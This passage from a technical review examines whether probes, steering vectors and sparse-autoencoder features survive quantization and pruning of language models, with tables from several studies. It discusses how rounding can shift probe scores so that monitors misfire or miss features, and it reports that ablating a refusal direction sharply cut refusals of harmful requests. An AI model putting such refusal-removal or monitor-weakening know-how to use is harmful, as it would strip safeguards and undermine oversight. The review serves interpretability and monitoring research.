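| Signal multiplied by 0.3 | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 |

Compared with retraining the probe, a new threshold recovered 91 percent of the accuracy lost to the large shift, but only 17 and 37 percent of that lost to the weaker signals. When nothing had changed, refitting the threshold slightly reduced accuracy, presumably because of sampling error.

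To tell the two problems apart, one can run the same prompts through both models and fit a straight line to the probe's scores:

new score ≈ a + b × old score

A pure shift gives b = 1 with every point on the line, while a weaker signal gives a smaller b and scatters the points. In Varshney's two examples, b was 0.69 and 0.45. This check needs no labels. Resetting the threshold just to restore a particular false positive rate requires only a set of harmless prompts.

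Real quantizers could cause either problem. Those that give each group of weights an offset might shift the scores, and in Varshney's 4-bit Qwen model, the activations extended about 7 percent less along the refusal direction than in the original. It isn't known how often such changes push a real probe's scores across its threshold. Duan measured how many positive examples the probes caught at low false positive rates, but reports the median changes only with quantization and fine-tuning combined. In Tsatsos's fine-tuned models, false alarms rose while AUC barely changed, so the small AUC changes in Duan's study don't show that the old thresholds are still right.

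### Steering a quantized model

Bhandari and Wade tested whether steering vectors computed in the quantized model itself still work. They steered the tone of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to INT8 and NF4 with bitsandbytes. They describe both methods as rounding only the weights, but LLM.int8(), the bitsandbytes 8-bit method, also rounds most of the activations that enter each weight matrix.

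Strong steering can make a model worse at other tasks, so they compared the models at strengths that had the same effect on tone. They measured how much steering reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems, which was 2 to 5 percentage points in the original models. With INT8, the drop was 1.0 point smaller on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger. This interval lies within the 3-point margin they had chosen in advance for treating two drops as equivalent. With NF4, the drop was 1.7 points smaller, but the interval ran from 6.7 smaller to 3.3 larger, which is too wide to support a conclusion. To have the same effect on tone, the quantized models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the original steering strength, with no consistent trend.

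Most of the uncertainty about NF4 comes from Mistral 7B. Rounding alone had reduced its accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 percent, so there was less accuracy left for steering to reduce.

Adding a vector meant to control the length of the models' reasoning made answers gradually longer until they reached the length limit. Subtracting it shortened answers by only 12 to 30 percent before the models began to return nothing. This abrupt failure occurred at every precision, so quantization didn't cause it.

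Makarov tested the harder case, in which the vector comes from the original model. The aim was to make 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Granite 3.1 less toxic. Makarov used an ordinary difference-in-means vector, as well as maps that cluster toxic and non-toxic activations, compute a direction for each toxic cluster, and give every token a mixture of these directions according to which clusters it is near. At the strongest setting, the ordinary vector reduced the original models' toxicity, as scored by a classifier, by 76 to 85 percent.

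On the NF4 models, Makarov compared tools moved from the original model with tools refitted on the quantized one. In 24 comparisons (four tools, three strengths and two models), the moved tool never left significantly more toxicity than the refitted one. The confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than 14 percent of the toxicity left by the ordinary vector. At the strongest setting, that is at most about 3 percent of the original toxicity. Refitting changed the ordinary vector by only 11 to 13 percent of its length, which can turn it by at most 7.5 degrees.

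The cluster maps have more parts that rounding could disturb, but the best of them kept its advantage over the ordinary vector after quantization. At the strongest setting, it left 39 percent less toxicity than the ordinary vector in the original Gemma and 61 percent less in the original Granite. With INT8 and NF4, it left 29 to 46 percent less in Gemma and 56 to 60 percent less in Granite.

For another map, the moved version did significantly better than the refitted one in four of six comparisons. That map varies a lot between refits, even on the original model, so the difference may be due to chance rather than a benefit of moving it.

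This is the most direct evidence that steering vectors transfer, but it covers one behaviour in two small models, with outputs of at most 50 tokens. Makarov also found that NF4 made the unsteered Granite model 12 percent more toxic. A vector can therefore work as well as before and still leave the quantized model more toxic than the steered original, unless one increases the vector's strength.

Varshney ran a larger test of refusal directions transferred from the original model, with 45,000 responses across three precisions. Varshney withheld the refusal rates because nobody had checked the refusal classifier against human judgement, but reported that removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests at every precision.

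### Models quantized with a rotation

No one appears to have published a test of probes or steering vectors on a model quantized with QuaRot or SpinQuant. Bhandari and Wade excluded QuaRot from their study. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rotated and rounded activations, but they measured what the models could still do, not whether probes still worked on the activations.

The results on unrotated models show that probes and steering vectors can tolerate a fair amount of rounding error. But they cover only part of what happens in a rotated model, because engineers use rotation mainly to round activations to 4 bits, and none of the tests of probes or steering vectors used fewer than 8 bits for activations.

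Testing a converted probe on the rotated model before and after rounding would separate the possible causes of failure. If its scores differ from the original probe's before rounding, the conversion is wrong. Any further change after rounding is due to the rounding. A probe retrained on the quantized model would show whether the information is still there.

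## Do sparse-autoencoder features survive quantization?

Researchers have three ways to check whether SAE features survive compression. In the frozen-SAE test, they run the same text through the original and compressed models, apply the original SAE to both, and compare how active each feature is on each token. In the retraining test, they train a new SAE on the compressed model's activations and count how many original features have a close match in the new SAE. In a causal test, they remove a feature and its match from the model separately and compare the effects on the output.

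These tests can give very different results. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) rounded stored GPT-2 activations from 32 to 16 bits. Every feature passed the frozen-SAE test, but only about 60 percent passed the retraining test.

### The original SAE on a quantized model

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan ran the frozen-SAE test on Pythia-70M and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Duan rounded the weights to between 8 and 4 bits without a rotation and left the activations unrounded. If x_t is a feature's activity on token t in the original model and y_t its activity in the quantized one, the feature's score is the correlation

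c = Σ_t (x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ_t (x_t − x̄)² × Σ_t (y_t − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are averages over all tokens. A feature survives if c is above 0.9 and counts as damaged if c is below 0.5. The test covers only features that are active on more than 0.1 percent of tokens in the original model.

| Weights | Pythia, survived | Pythia, damaged | Gemma, survived | Gemma, damaged | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
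|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At INT7, Gemma's perplexity improved even though 18.7 percent of its features fell below the threshold. When Duan gave the model more context, perplexity also improved at INT6, by 3.5 percent. Perplexity can therefore miss changes to features, as it can miss the loss of rare facts.

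The improvement may not carry over to normal use, because the unrounded model was already predicting text poorly. Its perplexity was 459 on blocks of 256 tokens and 46 with up to 2,048 tokens of context. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a loss equivalent to a perplexity of about 20 for the same model on similar text, with at most 128 tokens of context. Duan's blocks may have lacked the start marker, which many models depend on as an attention sink.

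The survival rates also depend heavily on the threshold. In Gemma at INT6, the median correlation was 0.903, so a slightly higher threshold would have counted most features as failed. In Pythia at INT6, 80.1 percent of features survived at a threshold of 0.8, but only 44.4 percent at 0.95. Most of the features that failed at INT6 had become less accurate but still correlated with the originals.

Different errors can also produce the same correlation of 0.9. Suppose a feature is rarely active and always either fully on or off. The correlation would be 0.9 if the feature missed 19 percent of the tokens where it was originally active and had no false alarms, or if it missed 10 percent and was wrongly active on the same number of other tokens. If its activation instead halved on every token, the correlation would be 1, but a monitor with a fixed threshold might stop detecting it.

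Features with high peak activations survived best. In Gemma at INT6, 92 percent of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5 percent in the bottom quarter. In Pythia the figures were 96 and 13 percent. The correlation itself helps to explain this. If rounding adds independent noise with variance n to a feature whose activity has variance s, then

c = 1 / √(1 + n/s)

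This falls below 0.9 once the noise variance exceeds about 23 percent of the feature's variance, which happens at a lower noise level for weak features.

Rarely active features were no more fragile than others of similar strength. This is compatible with the finding that rounding removes obscure facts first, because the features for those facts are likely to be among the ones excluded by the 0.1 percent cutoff. The cutoff excludes 56 percent of Gemma's dictionary and 83 percent of Pythia's.

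Duan also tested an earlier layer of Pythia, where 99.95 percent of features survived at INT6, compared with 62.4 percent at the main test layer. Duan treats this as confirming the general pattern, but the gap is so large that a survival rate from one layer can't describe a whole model. Errors from rounding the weights probably build up from layer to layer.

### Pruned models

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, studied pruning instead of quantization. They set half the weights of Gemma 2 2B to zero with Wanda, which removes weights that are small or have small inputs. On the residual stream of the pruned model, the original SAE explained 86.7 percent of the variance and a newly trained one explained 88.3 percent. On the output of a feed-forward block, the original explained 63 percent and the new one 75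 percent.

Better reconstruction didn't mean more useful features. Gupte and colleagues also tested the SAEs with RAVEL, which measures whether changing an SAE's features can alter one attribute of a person or place, such as a city's country, without altering others. On the residual stream, the new SAE did better on three attributes of cities, and the original on three attributes of Nobel laureates. On the feed-forward output, the original did better on all six. Retraining had no clear benefit, though part of this may reflect how well each SAE was trained.

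Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also conclude that existing SAEs remain usable after Wanda pruning. Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1 percent of the variance unexplained in the original model and 2.4 percent after they removed half the weights. But pruning raised perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so the model had practically stopped working. Since an SAE can evidently reconstruct nearly all the variance in a broken model's activations, explained variance is a poor test of whether the SAE's features still mean anything.

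### Sink tokens and the reconstruction score

Massive activations are a likely reason. SAE training minimizes squared error, so tokens with enormous activations influence it disproportionately. Delisle and Tan found that 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

Let w be the share of variance along this component. The unexplained fraction U is a weighted average:

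U_total = w U_first + (1 − w) U_rest

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so U_first is close to zero and

U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

In Qwen2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained, about 890 times the reported error. Gemma 3 1B shows a smaller gap. In its middle layer, public SAEs left 11 to 17 percent of the total variance unexplained, compared with 25 to 36 percent of the variance outside the first component. Borobia and colleagues report a much lower total error for a neighbouring layer, perhaps because they included the start marker.

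The simplest remedy is to leave out the start marker, as Google did for its Gemma SAEs. Excluding the first token lowered the first component's share of the variance from 97 percent to 4 percent in GPT-2 and 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The share fell only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 96 to 92 percent in Pythia-1.4B. The last two models probably also have massive activations at later tokens, such as the periods and line breaks that Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe.

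Another remedy is to scale every token's activation vector to the same length. OpenAI did this for its GPT-2 SAEs, after subtracting the mean of each token's coordinates. For one of these SAEs, on the original activations, the error outside the first component was 10.9 times the total error; on the normalized activations, it was 1.03 times the total.

Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's models, was instead trained on data that excluded tokens with extremely long activation vectors. Delisle and Tan estimate that this removes about 0.8 percent of tokens. The SAEs then have to skip the same tokens when they are used. At one early layer, a Qwen Scope SAE left 24 percent of the variance unexplained on ordinary tokens, but when the extreme tokens were included, it did worse than always predicting the average activation.

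Delisle and Tan's method removes the first component before the SAE processes an activation and adds it back afterwards. This reduced the error on the rest of the activation by 34 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, but by at most 5 percent in other models. Excluding tokens, scaling by length and removing a direction work as well on a rotated model as on an unrotated one, unlike standardizing each coordinate.

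Massive activations may also account for some dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found pairs of dense features in Google's Gemma SAEs that point in opposite directions along the first component. An SAE's feature activations usually can't be negative, so it needs two opposite features to represent a component that can be positive or negative.

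### The same data can produce different features

A retraining test has to allow for differences between SAEs trained on the same model and data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their features for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 entries.

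Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these features still had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features. The overlap between SAEs was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. SAEs that use TopK, which keeps only the k most active features for each token, overlapped less than those that use ReLU and a penalty on total activity.

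Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to the model are less reproducible than average. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. In five models with a very dominant first component, a random 50 would have included only 19 to 27 unmatched features.

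A two-dimensional example shows how massive activations can cause this. An SAE can represent the vector (10, 0) with one feature along (1, 0) at strength 10, or with two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 8.33, whose second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't favour either solution, so different seeds produce different combinations. Removing one of the two features then does damage partly because nothing cancels the other's second coordinate.

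A penalty on total activity favours the single feature, which has a total of 10 instead of 16.7. In GPT-2, adding a small penalty of this kind increased recurrence among the top 50 features from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. Removing the first component before training also increased recurrence, from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models.

### Why retraining needs a floor and a ceiling

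Yeung used the retraining test to study how to compress the activations stored for SAE training. In the main experiment, Yeung stored activations for 20 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2, compressed copies in various ways, and trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 entries on them. The SAEs in each comparison started with the same weights and were trained on the same tokens in the same order. A feature counted as recovered if its activity on new text correlated above 0.9 with that of some feature in the other SAE.

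Retraining on identical data recovered 100 percent of the features, which is the upper bound. When only the seed changed, retraining recovered 23.0 percent, which Yeung treats as the baseline that any compression method should beat.

Tiny changes to the data had large effects. When Yeung changed one value in a million (15,335 out of 15 billion) by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, only 70.5 percent of the features were recovered. Rounding every value to 16 bits changed the data about 100 million times as much, but 60.6 percent of the features were still recovered.

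The likely reason is that training amplifies small differences. With TopK, a tiny change can replace one active feature with another, so a different dictionary entry gets the next update, and that affects which features are active later. When Yeung altered a single batch by one part in 10 million at the start of training, recovery fell to 64.7 percent, but it was 99.9 percent when the same change was made halfway through. This suggests that most of an SAE's features settle early in training.

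Changing one stored value recovered 99.98 percent, but this doesn't show that a single change is harmless. The change's effect disappeared soon after the value was first used, and the lasting difference probably came from the second use, more than halfway through training.

Most of the features lost to these tiny changes had shifted rather than disappeared. When one value in a million was altered, lowering the correlation threshold to 0.7 raised recovery from 70.5 to 89.8 percent. A recovery rate of 60 percent therefore doesn't mean that compression destroyed 40 percent of the information. Ten times as much training also raised the floor from 23.0 to 42.3 percent.

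Starting weights can affect retraining tests in another way. Borobia and colleagues found that 50 to 80 percent of features matched between SAEs trained on original and lightly pruned models, compared with 2 to 4 percent between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. They take this as evidence that the matches are real. But they appear to have used the same seed for the original and pruned models, which would make the two SAEs more likely to learn similar directions.

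This could also explain their most surprising result, that rare features survived pruning best. In Gemma 3 1B with 30 percent of the weights removed by Wanda, 85 percent of the rarest fifth of features matched, compared with 35 percent of the most frequent fifth. Rare features get few updates during training, so they may have stayed near their shared starting directions. Duan's result on rare features doesn't have this problem, because the frozen-SAE test uses a single SAE.

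### Rotating stored activations

Yeung's comparison of 4-bit formats separates the effect of rotation from that of scaling. The basic format gives each token one scale, another standardizes each coordinate first, and a third standardizes each coordinate and then applies a random rotation. The table gives averages over three seeds, with the size of the error relative to the original activations.

| GPT-2 activations | Relative error | Features recovered |
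|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.02% | 59.3% |
| 4 bits, one scale per token | 46% | 16.0% |
| 4 bits, standardized | 10.3% | 38.0% |
| 4 bits, standardized and rotated | 10.0% | 37.7% |
| 32 bits, different seed | 0% | 23.0% |

Basic 4-bit rounding lost more features than a change of seed did, because a few outlier coordinates set the scale for each token. Standardizing prevented most of this loss without making the stored data larger, and adding a rotation made no measurable difference. Basic rounding did even worse in Pythia-1.4B, recovering 2.8 and 0.8 percent of features at two layers, against floors of 15.7 and 18.4 percent. The standardized and rotated version recovered about 26 percent at both layers.

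Standardization had already given every coordinate the same spread, which left little for rotation to improve. Yeung didn't test rotation alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked without standardization. Standardization is easier to apply to stored data than to a running model, because fast integer multiplication doesn't allow a separate scale for each input coordinate.

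Yeung also applied the rotation only to the stored activations and undid it before training each SAE. GPT-2 itself ran at full precision. The rounding happened once, so its errors never passed through later layers. As with probes and steering vectors, there appear to be no published SAE tests on models quantized with a rotation.

Rounding throughout a model may affect features much more than rounding once. With the original SAE, practically every feature had a correlation above 0.9 on Yeung's standardized and rotated 4-bit activations. In Duan's test of Gemma with 4-bit weights, only 12.4 percent of features did.

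Many of the features lost with good 4-bit storage would also have been lost with a new seed. Of the 774 features that Yeung found with all three seeds, the standardized and rotated format recovered 88.8 percent, and basic rounding recovered 58.9 percent. These comparisons are informative mainly for TopK, because with JumpReLU, another function that sets weak features to zero, 16-bit and rotated 4-bit storage both recovered about 26 percent, barely above the floor of 24 percent.

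Despite the loss of features, the SAE's reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 13.55 percent of the variance after training on 16-bit data to 13.59 percent after training on rotated 4-bit data.

Probes and steering vectors were much less sensitive. Yeung trained probes for film-review sentiment and news-article topic. Using standardized and rotated 4-bit data changed their accuracy by about 0.1 points or less, and their directions had cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.97 with the originals. Basic 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy by 6.1 and 5.5 points and reduced the cosine similarities to about 0.5. The contrast with SAEs makes sense because a standard linear probe has a single best solution, while SAE training has many.

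A probe's direction can change a lot while its accuracy barely changes. When Yeung kept only the 256 largest principal components, accuracy on film reviews fell by less than half a point, but the cosine similarity between the probe's new and original directions was only 0.50.

To test steering, Yeung computed difference-in-means vectors from the compressed data and added them to the residual stream of GPT-2. Vectors from the rotated 4-bit data had almost exactly the same effect as the originals. Vectors from basic 4-bit data matched the originals less closely, with a cosine similarity between effects of 0.97 for film reviews and 0.83 for news.

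### Do matching features do the same thing?

Two features can be active on the same tokens and still affect the model differently. Yeung tested for this with 300 features sampled from the SAE trained on full-precision data. For each feature, Yeung removed its contribution from GPT-2's residual stream on 32 passages where it was most active and recorded how the predicted probabilities changed. Yeung then did the same with the feature's best match in another SAE, and counted the effects as the same if the two changes had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

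| The other SAE's training | Same effect, all 300 features | Same effect, pairs with correlation above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit data | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Standardized 4-bit data | 38.7% | 73.3% |
| Basic 4-bit data | 12.7% | 46.8% |
| Different seed | about 23% | 54–64% |

The causal test ranks the methods in the same order as the retraining test, which makes the ranking more credible. But highly correlated pairs didn't always have the same effect. With basic 4-bit data, fewer than half of the pairs that counted as matches did.

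Borobia and colleagues tried a different causal test on pruned models and found that features with close matches were no more important than features without them. The effects of removing the two kinds on the output differed by at most 1.2 percent. Their procedure replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, and compared the result with the unmodified model. The SAE's reconstruction error therefore affected every measurement and probably hid the effects of single features. Yeung avoided this by removing only the feature's contribution from the activation.

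Delisle and Tan tested whether editing features ranked as important changes what a model does. They edited five of the 50 top-ranked features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the ordinary ranking. With the same SAE, it worked 32 percent of the time when they excluded features that pointed partly along the first principal component.

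Duan didn't run a causal test, so we don't know whether the many features with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9 in a quantized model still work for steering. Yeung's results give some reason to think they might. Even among pairs with correlations below 0.5, the median cosine similarity between the two features' effects was 0.41 to 0.55, depending on how the second SAE was trained.
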